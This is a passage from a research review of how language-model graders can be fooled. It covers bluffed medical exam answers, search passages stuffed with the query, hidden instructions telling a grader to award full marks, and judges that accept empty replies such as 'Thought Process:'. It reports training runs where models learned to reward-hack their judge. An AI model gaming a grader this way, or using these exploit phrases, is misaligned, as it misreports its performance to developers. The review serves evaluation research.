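Training on simulated answers gave ACTA examples of bluffing to match against. When the training data included all three kinds, the false-pass rate fell to about 4 percent or less on each, and the F1 score on real responses stayed at 0.98. A harder test left one kind out of training and then tested ACTA on that kind. ACTA still passed far fewer mixed answers and summaries than it had before training on simulated answers, but it was no better at rejecting vignette words.

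Combining ACTA with four other classifiers trained on medical and scientific text helped further. One version of this combination passed 4.0 percent of vignette-word answers when it had not been trained on such answers, and 1.4 percent when it had. All these results come from simulated bluffs, and real students might write something different.

### GPT-4 on the same bluffs

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question and asked it to score the response. GPT-4 rejected 99 of 100 mixed answers, which had been ACTA's greatest weakness. It was weaker on answers made of vignette words, accepting 11 of 100. With only 100 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 19 percent, so GPT-4 may have been no worse than the original ACTA on these. On real responses, it was 93 percent accurate.

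GPT-4's explanations suggest that it sometimes accepted answers without the required fact because they contained the expected pattern of symptoms. For example, it accepted "man, 36, suffers sleepiness, ED, weight gain, hypertension" where the correct answer was a sleep study. The response lists reasons to order the test but never names it.

In other cases the response was a few general words that gave no clue to the disease. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 had worked out the disease from the question and then accepted the response as if it contained the answer. This is almost the reverse of the bookshop problem described earlier, in which wrong answers misled GPT-4 about a sum it could solve, because here its ability to solve the question may have caused the mistake. This evidence is only suggestive, though, since a model's explanation doesn't always accurately describe how it reached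 a verdict.

The researchers also tried adding sample correct answers to the prompt, with and without the question. The prompt without samples performed best overall, so sample answers don't always help.

### Repeated, shuffled and off-topic answers

Newer grading systems seem to resist some of the tricks that fooled older ones. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested an automated grader on an exam that describes difficult situations, such as two friends clashing over a group project, and asks students how to handle them. Each question assesses one skill, such as collaboration. Prompted models from the GPT-5 family check each answer for specific features, such as a suggestion for resolving the conflict, and a regression weights those features to match human scores.

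Walsh and Ivan altered 545 real answers and graded them again. They also moved answers to questions they were not written for.

| Change | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Sentence restating the scenario added | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful added | 3.28 |
| Answer moved to another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Answer moved to a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

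Repeating the answer, the most effective trick against e-rater in 2001, lowered the score. But in an earlier study that Walsh and Ivan cite, it raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale. That study's grader also used a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, so a newer architecture alone doesn't prevent the problem. Grading for particular features may help, because repeating an answer adds no new ones.

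The test is limited evidence about keyword-heavy answers because the added sentences came after a real answer, which could still earn its usual marks. An answer that only restated the scenario might have scored very differently. Both researchers also work for the company that administers the exam.

Moving the answers to different questions was a closer test, because a moved answer can contain the right kind of language without addressing the question. The grader took off about 1.4 points on average when the new question assessed a different skill, but only about 0.7 when it assessed the same one. Some of the remaining credit may be fair, since good advice about collaboration can apply to more than one situation. Still, only 13 percent of the answers moved to another question on the same skill received the lowest score.

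Other prompted judges did worse. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) describes a competition in which language models took the roles of teachers, students and evaluators. Nonsensical questions and answers fooled the evaluators "very easily". When the organisers shuffled questions and answers on the same topic, the evaluators still gave the mismatched pairs relatively high scores. They also often accepted passages copied from the source text instead of proper answers. The best evaluator appeared to be built on Gemma-3-27b-it, a fairly small open model.

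The two studies used different models, tasks and scales, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the grader's design. Both found that an answer on the right subject can earn credit even when it belongs to another question. Unlike e-rater, language-model judges can also follow instructions hidden in an essay. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), adding a command to award full marks raised GPT-4.1's scores by an average of 6.43 points out of 27.

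### Grading students who are trying to answer

Most exam answers are sincere attempts, and automated graders can grade these well. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on 631 German responses from economics and medical students. They replaced one human grader with a model and measured whether the group still agreed as well as before. With the best combination of model and prompt, agreement stayed the same or improved on 91 of 103 criteria. That result came from a search over 523 prompt configurations, so a school that just picked a model and wrote a prompt might do worse. The researchers say schools still need to check the scores against human grades.

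It can be hard to decide how strictly a model should grade. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six model configurations, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, grade about 28 university maths exams. With a strict prompt, the models withheld credit for partly correct reasoning, and a more generous prompt brought every model's scores closer to the human scores. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in the total score fell from 12.7 to 8.0 points, but the correlation with human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, so its scores were worse at separating strong students from weak ones. The study didn't test whether the generous prompt also gave more credit to bluffs.

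Fine-tuned classifiers can beat prompted judges when enough graded answers are available. Agarwal, Moghimi and Haudek (2025), in *AI-Enabled grading with near-domain data for scaling feedback with human-level accuracy*, trained small classifiers on answers to related biology questions. These outperformed GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in some cases by more than 10 to 20 percent, even when the GPT models had reference answers. But the dataset excluded some nonsensical responses, such as "IDK", so the comparison doesn't show which type of grader better rejects nonsense.

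## Nonsense passages that contain the search query

A student could have written any of the simulated bluffs on the medical exam. Search engine researchers went further and gave language-model judges passages of random words with a search query inserted. These passages don't answer the query, so the researchers knew the correct grade without asking a human grader.

### Grading search results from 0 to 3

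To compare search systems, researchers need to know which passages answer which queries. They combine a fixed set of passages, a list of queries and a grade for each passage into a test collection. The best-known collections come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run every year since the early 1990s.

The collections in this section mostly use a scale with four grades. The examples below are invented, for the query "do goldfish grow".

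| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3, perfectly relevant | The whole passage is about the query and gives the answer | A passage on how goldfish grow throughout their lives |
| 2, highly relevant | The passage gives some answer, but it is unclear or buried in other material | A guide to cleaning tanks that mentions that goldfish keep growing |
| 1, related | The passage is on the subject but doesn't answer the query | Advice on feeding goldfish |
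| 0, irrelevant | The passage has nothing to do with the query | Advice on filing a tax return |

When researchers need a yes-or-no label, they usually count grades 2 and 3 as relevant and grades 0 and 1 as not relevant.

### A query among 100 random words

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere, all released by mid-2024. Each model first graded 4,222 real passages that NIST's graders had already graded, using three prompts. The basic prompt described the scale and asked for a number, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked how useful the passage would be to someone writing a report. Measured by kappa, several of the larger models agreed with NIST's graders about as well as people had agreed with each other in earlier studies.

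Agreement differed between the two labels, which the overall figure does not show. The table shows results for five models with the basic prompt. NIST's graders called 33 percent of the passages relevant.

| Judge | Passages it called relevant | "Not relevant" labels that people confirmed | "Relevant" labels that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 92% | 56% |
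| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 92% | 49% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Command-R+ | 84% | 98% | 39% |

Part of this gap comes from the mix of passages. People rejected two-thirds of them, so they would agree with 67 percent of the "not relevant" labels from a judge that labelled at random, but only 33 percent of its "relevant" labels. The judges' leniency explains much of the rest. From the figures, we can infer that GPT-4o rejected about 85 percent of the passages that people rejected, GPT-4 about 65 percent and Command-R+ about 23 percent.

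Alaofi and colleagues read the false passes and noticed that many contained the query's words but no useful answer. GPT-4's false passes contained 80 percent of the query's words on average, compared with 69 percent for the passages it correctly rejected. This is only weak evidence of keyword matching, because a passage that shares more words with the query may also be closer to the query's subject and harder to grade.

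Random passages remove that ambiguity because their correct grade is always 0. For each of 53 queries, the researchers drew 100 words at random from the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English texts. They inserted the query at random, either whole or with its words scattered through the passage. A shortened, invented example with the whole query "do goldfish grow" is "treaty window of eleven do goldfish grow seldom county the brass".

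With the basic prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26 percent of the random passages that contained the whole query (about 14 of 53) as perfectly relevant. With so few passages, the true rate could plausibly be from 16 to 40 percent. GPT-4 made fewer such errors when the query words were scattered, or with either of the other prompts. GPT-4o made very few errors on random passages. Most of the other models made some.

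The researchers also inserted queries into real passages that both the model and NIST's graders had rejected. More of these passages than of the random ones received grades above 0, but GPT-4 with the basic prompt mostly gave them a 1. This error is less serious because a 1 means only that a passage seems related. Many of these passages probably were close to the query's subject, since a search system had originally returned each of them for the same query.

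In another test, the researchers put a false statement in front of each passage saying that it was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer. All the large models except Command-R+ still gave every random passage a 0. GPT-4 was one of these models, although it sometimes gave full marks to nonsense passages that contained the query itself.

Judges that agreed more with people tended to make smaller errors on passages with inserted queries, but agreement only partly predicted these errors. Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, kappa had a correlation of −0.678 with the average error, which means it accounted for slightly less than half of the variation. The basic prompt did well on kappa but badly on the inserted queries, so a team that chose its prompt by kappa alone could easily have picked the more vulnerable one.

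Alaofi and colleagues point out that words matching the query can sway people too. They didn't ask people to grade the random passages, but a careful reader would hardly call one perfectly relevant.

### Words without meaning, and meaning without the words

An inserted query adds both individual words and a complete phrase, so it is unclear which of them raises the grade. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated the two. They tested four small open models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, on TREC passages from 2019 and 2020. They took passages that both people and the model had rejected and added one sentence at the beginning. For the query "do goldfish grow", the three versions were:

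- An answer that avoids the query's words: "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan under suitable conditions." (Cyprinids are the carp family, which includes goldfish.)
- The query's words without an answer: a sentence stating that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping.
- The query by itself.

Most of the models gave a 1 or a 2 to passages with the first sentence. Yu and colleagues see the rarity of 3s as a sign that the models undervalue meaning when the expected words are missing. But the rest of the passage is irrelevant, so by the scale's wording a 2 is correct and only the 1s are too low.

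The second sentence should have left the grade at 0, and it mostly did with Qwen-3-8B, but Gemma-3-4B graded these passages about as highly as those that contained a real answer. The query alone had the largest effect. Gemma rated most passages perfectly relevant when they began with the query, while Qwen and Mistral-7B changed their grades much less. A whole query therefore seems to matter more than its separate words, which is consistent with GPT-4's results on random text.

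The models were lenient even without inserted sentences. On the 2019 passages, each model graded higher than people did at least about half the time, and lower only 8 to 12 percent of the time. Few of these errors were a 3 for a passage that people had graded 0. More often, a model gave an irrelevant passage a 1 or a 2.

Length also affected the grades. Yu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, shorten or expand passages and check that the meaning stayed the same. All four models gave the shortened versions lower grades. Expanding a passage tended to raise a low grade but could reduce a high one, so grades didn't simply rise with length. Switching between the active and passive voice made almost no difference.

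### Equal confidence in right and wrong grades

A lenient judge would be easier to use if it were less confident when it was wrong. Yu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the grade it chose. The table gives the average confidence for the 2019 passages, counting grades of 2 and 3 as "relevant".

| Judge | Graded higher than people did | Confidence when "relevant" was right | Confidence when "relevant" was wrong |
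|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.8% | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.2% | 0.939 | 0.932 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.7% | 0.902 | 0.881 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 47.0% | 0.977 | 0.976 |

Gemma's confidence was slightly higher for its false passes than for its correct ones. Llama had the largest gap, at only two percentage points.

Confidence was no more informative when the model had to choose between two passages. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, and the model changed its choice in 24 to 45 percent of pairs. In about three-quarters of these contradictions, its confidence was above 0.95 both times. When the model picked the same passage both times, it was right in 85 to 93 percent of cases, so consistency was a much better sign of a correct choice than confidence.

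This is a problem for a popular way to reduce human grading. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes research that aims to let models decide the cases they are confident about and send only the uncertain ones to people. With these four models, most false passes would never reach a person. Larger models' confidence may be more informative, but Yu and colleagues didn't test this.

*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) tested graders on whether texts complied with rules for financial firms. In a similar set-up, a program that counted keywords graded each text first and consulted a language-model judge only if the score fell between 0.4 and 0.6. On texts stuffed with the right phrases for one set of rules, the combination had an accuracy of 0 percent. The keywords pushed every score outside that range, so the program never consulted the judge.

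### A study that found almost no effect from keywords

Tamber and Lin repeated the keyword test in *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) and got a very different result. They used the same basic prompt as Alaofi and colleagues, with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 8B as judges. They inserted the query or its main words up to three times into both real passages on random subjects and passages of scrambled words.

GPT-4o gave at most 1 percent of these passages a grade of 2 or higher in any version of the test. Llama stayed below 6 percent in every version but one, in which it gave a 2 to 22.3 percent of scrambled passages with the main words added at the end.

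Tamber and Lin found a much larger effect when they did the reverse and put a random sentence at the start of a relevant passage. GPT-4o still gave 97.9 percent of these passages at least a 2 and called 53.2 percent perfectly relevant. A grade of 2 is defensible, because the scale assigns it to an answer hidden among extraneous material, which describes these passages well. The perfect grades are harder to defend, because a passage that opens with an unrelated sentence is not wholly about the query. Because the passages still contain a real answer, this test measures whether a judge penalises irrelevant additions, not whether it accepts nonsense.

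They also tried a stricter prompt that ruled out a perfect grade of 3 for any passage with unrelated content. Averaged over several versions of the test, the share of perfect grades from GPT-4o fell from about 42 percent to about 10 percent. But on ordinary passages, its grades moved further from human graders', and the average error rose from 0.56 to 0.64 on one collection and from 0.46 to 0.56 on the other.

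### Why the results differ

The choice of model explains much of the apparent disagreement. Alaofi and colleagues also found that GPT-4o made very few errors on random passages, so the studies agree on the only model they both tested. The 26 percent figure came from GPT-4, which Tamber and Lin didn't test. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Qwen and Mistral are small but were much less affected by the query than GPT-4 or Gemma.

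Tamber and Lin used the prompt with which GPT-4 had failed, so the prompt can't explain why they found so little of this error. The choice of prompt still affects how often a given model makes the error, as GPT-4's better results with the other two prompts showed. Missing detail about what the searcher wants may contribute. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) compared judges that received only a query with judges that also received a description of the searcher's need and criteria for relevance. The judges with only a query called many more passages relevant and agreed less with people. The added detail helped even when another model had written it. Keller and colleagues didn't test nonsense passages, so it's unknown whether the added detail also helps judges reject them.

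The studies also differed in their passages and scoring. Tamber and Lin drew their real passages at random from a collection of millions, so few would have been related to the query. Alaofi and colleagues used rejected search results, which were more likely to be on a related subject. Tamber and Lin also counted only grades of 2 and 3 as successful attacks, while Alaofi and colleagues averaged all the errors. A judge that raised many passages from 0 to 1 would therefore look robust in Tamber and Lin's study but vulnerable in Alaofi and colleagues'.

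The form of the query also matters. Tamber and Lin repeated the test using scientific claims as queries, and Llama gave 40.2 percent of scrambled passages containing the claim a 2 or higher, compared with about 1 percent or less for ordinary TREC queries. A likely reason is that a claim such as "vitamin C shortens colds" (an invented example) could itself appear in a relevant passage, while the question "do goldfish grow" contains no answer.

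Adding the query did not raise GPT-4o's grades for unrelated passages, but it often did for partly relevant ones. When Tamber and Lin added the query to passages that GPT-4o had graded 2, the model raised 46 percent of them to 3.

In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) inserted queries in eight languages into real passages and counted how often two newer open models graded a passage too high. The rate rose from 22 percent to between 25 and 31 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the language, and from 26 percent to between 30 and 38 percent for Qwen3-32B. Elsewhere the paper gives starting rates three points lower, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but it occurred in every language.

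Inserted instructions had a larger effect in some languages, raising GPT-OSS's rate to 69 percent in English. A filter that used a language model to remove such instructions brought the rates nearly back to their original levels, but it usually missed inserted queries. When Vo and colleagues adapted the filter to look for queries, reworded queries often got past it. Queries are harder to filter than instructions because a good passage may legitimately contain the query.

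In these studies, some language-model judges give high grades to nonsense that contains the query. Others reject the nonsense but still overrate real passages that contain the query. This second error is more likely to affect ordinary search results.

### Judges from 2026

None of these studies gave random passages to the leading models of 2026. GPT-4o's results suggest that newer models may do well on this test, but two studies of other grading tasks give reason for caution.

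*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges that included Claude models and GPT-5.6. It inserted notes to the grader into answers and told the judges to ignore claims about grading. Most of the language-model judges largely ignored the notes, and their accuracy often improved. Claude Haiku's rose from 74.6 to 88.1 percent, apparently because it treated the note as evidence against the answer. But fake citations changed about 30 percent of verdicts for every language-model judge, including Claude Opus with extended reasoning. So recent judges can ignore an obvious attempt at manipulation and still respond to a superficial sign of quality.

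In the benchmark on financial rules, two judges from different model families gave substantially different verdicts on the same keyword-stuffed texts. A good result for one current model is therefore weak evidence that another will do well.

### Can judges replace the human graders at TREC?

These errors matter for a dispute among search researchers over whether language models should replace human graders for TREC collections. Grading a typical TREC task takes about six contractors two to four weeks.

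Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, argued for replacing human graders with language models. They used 77 sets of search results that 19 teams had submitted to a 2024 TREC task. NIST's graders judged results for 27 queries without help from a model. UMBRELA, an automatic grader running on GPT-4o, judged results for all 301 queries.

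The researchers ranked the systems by each set of grades for the 27 shared queries and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.89, so the two rankings disagreed on about one pair of systems in 18. For single queries, tau averaged 0.55; many of the errors therefore cancelled out over the full set. Having people correct UMBRELA's grades, or having UMBRELA remove irrelevant passages first, brought no clear improvement. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that automatic grades could replace human ones for comparing systems.

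The researchers acknowledged that UMBRELA was more lenient than people. It called 384 passages perfectly relevant that people considered only highly relevant, compared with 263 on which both gave the top grade. In some disagreements, UMBRELA favored passages that lacked the key term. For a query about the Roman general Marius, it gave full marks to a series of clues that described him without naming him, while the human grader called the passage irrelevant. The study had no second human grader, so it couldn't show how much of the disagreement would be normal between two people.

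Ian Soboroff of NIST worked on that study, but earlier the same year, in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024), he had argued against replacing human graders. His argument starts from the fact that a system gets a perfect score by matching the grades in the collection. A system loses points if it finds a relevant passage that the grades mark as irrelevant, so no system can score higher than the grader that produced the grades, even if its results are better.

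Human grades impose the same limit, but Soboroff considers human performance the right goal for a search engine. Grading with a language model would make that model the goal. Developers already build such models into their search systems, and a newer, better model could score worse than the old one because its answers differed from the old one's mistakes. Soboroff accepts some other uses, such as looking for mistakes in human grades or producing rough training data. A model could also supply the grades if it had relevance information that the systems under test lacked.

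Clarke and Dietz (2024) challenged the evidence in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. Clearly bad systems made high agreement easier to reach, as on MT-Bench. Among the 20 best systems, tau fell to 0.51, so the automatic and human rankings disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. Researchers who want to show an improvement usually compare systems near the top, where the automatic ranking was least reliable. Clarke and Dietz concede that some of this disagreement could be noise, since people had graded only 27 queries.

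They also showed that a team could exploit the automatic grader without writing any nonsense, by choosing passages that a similar judge graded highly. A system from Clarke's university pooled results from 15 searches, had GPT-4o grade them and put the highest-graded ones first. It came 5th in the automatic ranking and 28th in the human one.

An honest team could cause the same problem by using a language model to improve its results. Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every team reordered its results by UMBRELA's grades. The results improved by people's grades, so UMBRELA was useful as part of a search engine, but it no longer worked as a measure of quality. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 by people's. Among the five best systems, tau was −0.40, so the two rankings disagreed on the order of more pairs of systems than they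 agreed on.

In experiments on older TREC collections, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found further evidence that language-model judges favour search systems that also use language models. The judges also had trouble detecting small but real differences between systems.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The 2024 results support using a judge to rank a varied group of systems whose developers haven't optimised for it. As with the trivia answers, the ranking can be wrong if the judge's errors affect some systems more than others, for instance when one system returns more of the passages that the judge overrates. Search engines can also retrieve passages stuffed with the query and pass them to the judge. When Tamber and Lin inserted a query three times into scrambled words, BGE-large, a widely used retrieval model, ranked the resulting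 passage first among millions 39 percent of the time.

In practice, organisations have kept people involved in grading. Balog and colleagues report that Microsoft's Bing, which has used language-model grades since late 2022, regularly compares them with grades from trained people. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that TREC also kept human graders for its 2025 task. Each query was split into narrower questions, and a passage's grade depended on how many of these it addressed. The prompt for automatic grading requires detailed treatment of each question, with the warning that "mere mentions or vague references do not qualify".

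## Empty and wrong replies marked correct

Some language-model judges have marked a reply correct when it consisted of a single colon, even though they had the correct answer as a reference. Questions with one correct answer should be the easiest to grade, because the judge only has to compare the reply with the reference. A search passage can be partly relevant, which leaves more room for disagreement about its grade.

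Language-model judges usually grade ordinary replies well. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge that compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers agreed with human graders 88.3 percent of the time. Most disagreements arose because the judge was stricter. In 10.8 percent of cases it rejected an answer that people accepted, for example because the answer was accurate but not specific enough, and in only 0.9 percent did it accept an answer that people rejected.

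A simple program can also compare a reply with a reference, but it may mark a right answer wrong if the answer is in an unexpected form. On VerifyBench, a test built on human labels, the program math-verify graded 67 percent of replies correctly, compared with 94 percent for GPT-4o. Developers therefore have a good reason to prefer a language model.

### A training run that stopped producing answers

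Developers also use these judges to train models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model answers a question, and the judge compares the reply with a reference answer. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Training makes rewarded replies more likely, so if the judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of reply, the model will produce more replies of that kind.

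*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that failed in this way. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5 72B as the judge. Early in the run, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and stayed that short. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It replied to 94 percent of them with only "Thought Process:", and to most of the others with a similar opening, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90 percent of these replies correct.

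This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the grader instead of answering better. The model can learn to do this without planning to. If it produces an empty reply by chance and receives a reward, training makes it more likely to produce empty replies.

The replies contained none of the keywords a grader would expect. One question asked how much money Ali has if he starts with $21 and Leila gives him half of her $100. The judge accepted the reply "Solution" even though the reference answer was 71, so shared vocabulary can't explain the verdict.

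### Which judges accept an empty reply

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten empty replies. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers paired each reply with about 18,000 questions from five sets, ranging from general knowledge to olympiad mathematics. The right verdict was always "no", and the prompt for the general-purpose models told them to answer "no" if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

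The table compares the results with agreement on 500 ordinary replies, which five of the researchers graded by majority vote. The worst case is the highest rate for any one reply on any one set of questions.

| Judge | Empty replies passed, average | Empty replies passed, worst case | Kappa with people on ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Llama-3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
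| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | not given |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not given |

Qwen2.5 72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it passed two-thirds of the empty replies. A team that tested it only on ordinary replies would have missed this problem. Qwen2.5 7B agreed with people less but was much harder to fool.

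Pass rates also vary widely around these averages, depending on the question set and the reply. Claude Sonnet 4 passed less than 1 percent of empty replies on one set of general questions, but passed a blank space 57.7 percent of the time on MATH, a set of high-school problems. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o passed a comma 0.3 percent of the time and "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6 percent of the time.

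Blocking the ten known replies would not fix this. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to the three English phrases and tried a few on GPT-4o. It accepted "Let's do this step by step." as a correct answer to half of the GSM8K questions. It accepted "Solution:" 37 percent of the time and "The solution" only 8 percent, so small changes in wording had large and unpredictable effects.

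All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may be different for current models. The weakness also appeared in grading without a reference. Zhao and colleagues cite 2024 work by another team showing that "null models", which produce nonsensical text, could get high scores on several chat benchmarks.

### Is the judge grading its own answer?

Zhao and colleagues tested seven Qwen2.5 models to see whether the judge's size explained the false passes. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, passed the fewest empty replies, but it was useless as a judge, with a kappa of 0.10. The rate of false passes was much higher at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, low again at 7 and 14 billion, and higher again at 32 and 72 billion.

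They suggest that the smallest model detects only that two texts look different, while the next two detect a loose similarity but can't check it. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models compare the texts properly. The largest models solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of the reply. If their solution is right, it matches the reference, and they answer "yes".

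GPT-4 may have made the same mistake on the medical exam, where it accepted vague answers, apparently because it had worked out the disease itself. But the evidence for the explanation is incomplete. In the first version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues wrote that they had observed the largest models doing this. In the later version, they reported seeing it sometimes in Claude Sonnet 4 and seldom in other models, and they presented the rest as a hypothesis.

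To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt so that the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5 72B's false-pass rate fell from 88 to 0 percent on GSM8K and from 79 to 3 percent on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62 to 50 percent, so something else must have caused most of those errors. The question also can't always be removed, because a grader often needs it to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

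In another experiment, the researchers asked four judges to reason step by step before each verdict, and took the majority of five verdicts. If a judge compares the reference with its own solution, reasoning should produce more false passes on easy questions, which it can solve, than on hard ones. The table shows the average false-pass rates on GSM8K and on AIME, a set of competition problems.

| Judge | GSM8K, verdict only | GSM8K, with reasoning | AIME, verdict only | AIME, with reasoning |
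|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88% | 96% | 54% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 88% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama-3 70B | 83% | 97% | 89% | 57% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 78% | 82% | 8% |

With reasoning, all four judges passed far more empty replies on GSM8K, the easier set, than on AIME. This fits well with the explanation that judges solve the problems themselves, though Llama-3 70B passed 57 percent of the empty AIME replies and almost certainly could not solve that many of the problems. Without reasoning, the pattern is less consistent. Both Llama models passed slightly more empty replies on AIME than on GSM8K, and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 28 percent on AIME but only 5 percent on GSM8K. Self-solving probably accounts for some of the false passes, but not all.

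The finding that medium-sized judges are safest is also tentative, because it comes from one family of models. Llama-3 8B is about the same size as Qwen2.5 7B but marked six times as many empty replies correct.

### Teaching a judge to reject empty replies

Training a judge on examples of empty replies worked much better than asking it to reason. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded replies from an earlier project. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled those sentences incorrect. One sentence listed the three statistics that a question about students' donations asked for but didn't calculate any of them. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples.

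The 7-billion-parameter version marked 0.1 percent of the empty replies correct on average and 2.9 percent in the worst case. Its kappa with people was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's, so it did not avoid these errors simply by rejecting more replies. The 32-billion version marked 0.8 percent correct on average. The training data contained none of the ten test replies.

Much of the improvement, though, came from the original 160,000 replies. The earlier project had trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on those alone, and that judge passed only 1.1 percent of empty replies, compared with 12.6 percent for the untrained model. The new examples mainly helped with the worst case, which fell from 11.5 to 2.9 percent. The labels for the original data came from Qwen2.5 72B, the judge that had caused the failed training run. The smaller model seems to have learned to compare replies with references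 without picking up the larger model's weakness, perhaps because few of the replies it was trained on were empty.

The test replies also closely resembled the training examples. A model trained against the new judge could still find a different kind of reply that the judge wrongly accepts, such as a longer one that looks like a complete answer.

### One training run in sixteen

Replies of that kind later arose by accident in a project that Su (2026) describes in *When the Judge Gets Played*. The project aimed to train models to decline unanswerable questions without getting worse at maths and factual questions. Su's team trained each of four models with four mixtures of rewards, for 16 runs in total. For factual questions, GPT-4o compared the model's answer with a reference and supplied the reward. The training questions came from HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining several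 facts. The team also tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training, again with GPT-4o as the judge.

Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. In the other, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, and its score on SimpleQA stayed near 5 percent for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95 percent over the next few hundred. A small model can't suddenly learn thousands of facts that are not in its training data, so the team suspected the judge.

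To check, Su took a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training and looked for the reference answer, or its main words, in each reply. They call a reply a phantom if the judge marked it correct but it contained neither. The phantom rate is the share of phantoms among replies the judge marked correct.

| Model | Contained the reference | Judge marked correct | Phantom rate |
|---|---|---|---|
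| Qwen3-4B before this training | 8.0% | 5.3% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed rewards | 10.0% | 4.7% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only (the suspect run) | 6.7% | 31.3% | 85% |

After training, the judge marked 47 of the suspect model's 150 replies correct, up from 8 before, but 40 of those 47 (85 percent) did not contain the reference. The number of all replies that contained the reference fell from 12 to 10 (6.7 percent), so the model had not improved. Su's opening summary describes the 6.7 percent as a share of the replies marked correct, but only a share of all replies is consistent with a phantom rate of 85 percent. On HotpotQA, the judge marked 50.7 percent correct, and only 16.0 percent contained the reference.

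Su doesn't explain why the training curve reached 95 percent when the figure in the table is 31.3 percent. The two may come from different versions of the model or different settings for generating replies. The gap is too large to be chance, since a result of 31.3 percent on 150 questions is compatible with a true rate of roughly 24 to 39 percent. It is also too large to be random variation in the judge, because when the team had GPT-4o grade the same replies five times, the share it marked correct stayed between 32 and 34 percent. The lower figure is safer to use because all the checks concern the replies behind it.

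The judge gave between 95 and 97 percent of replies the same grade in all five gradings, which showed that the false passes were repeated errors rather than random slips. The judges that scored GPT-2's answers also repeated their errors.

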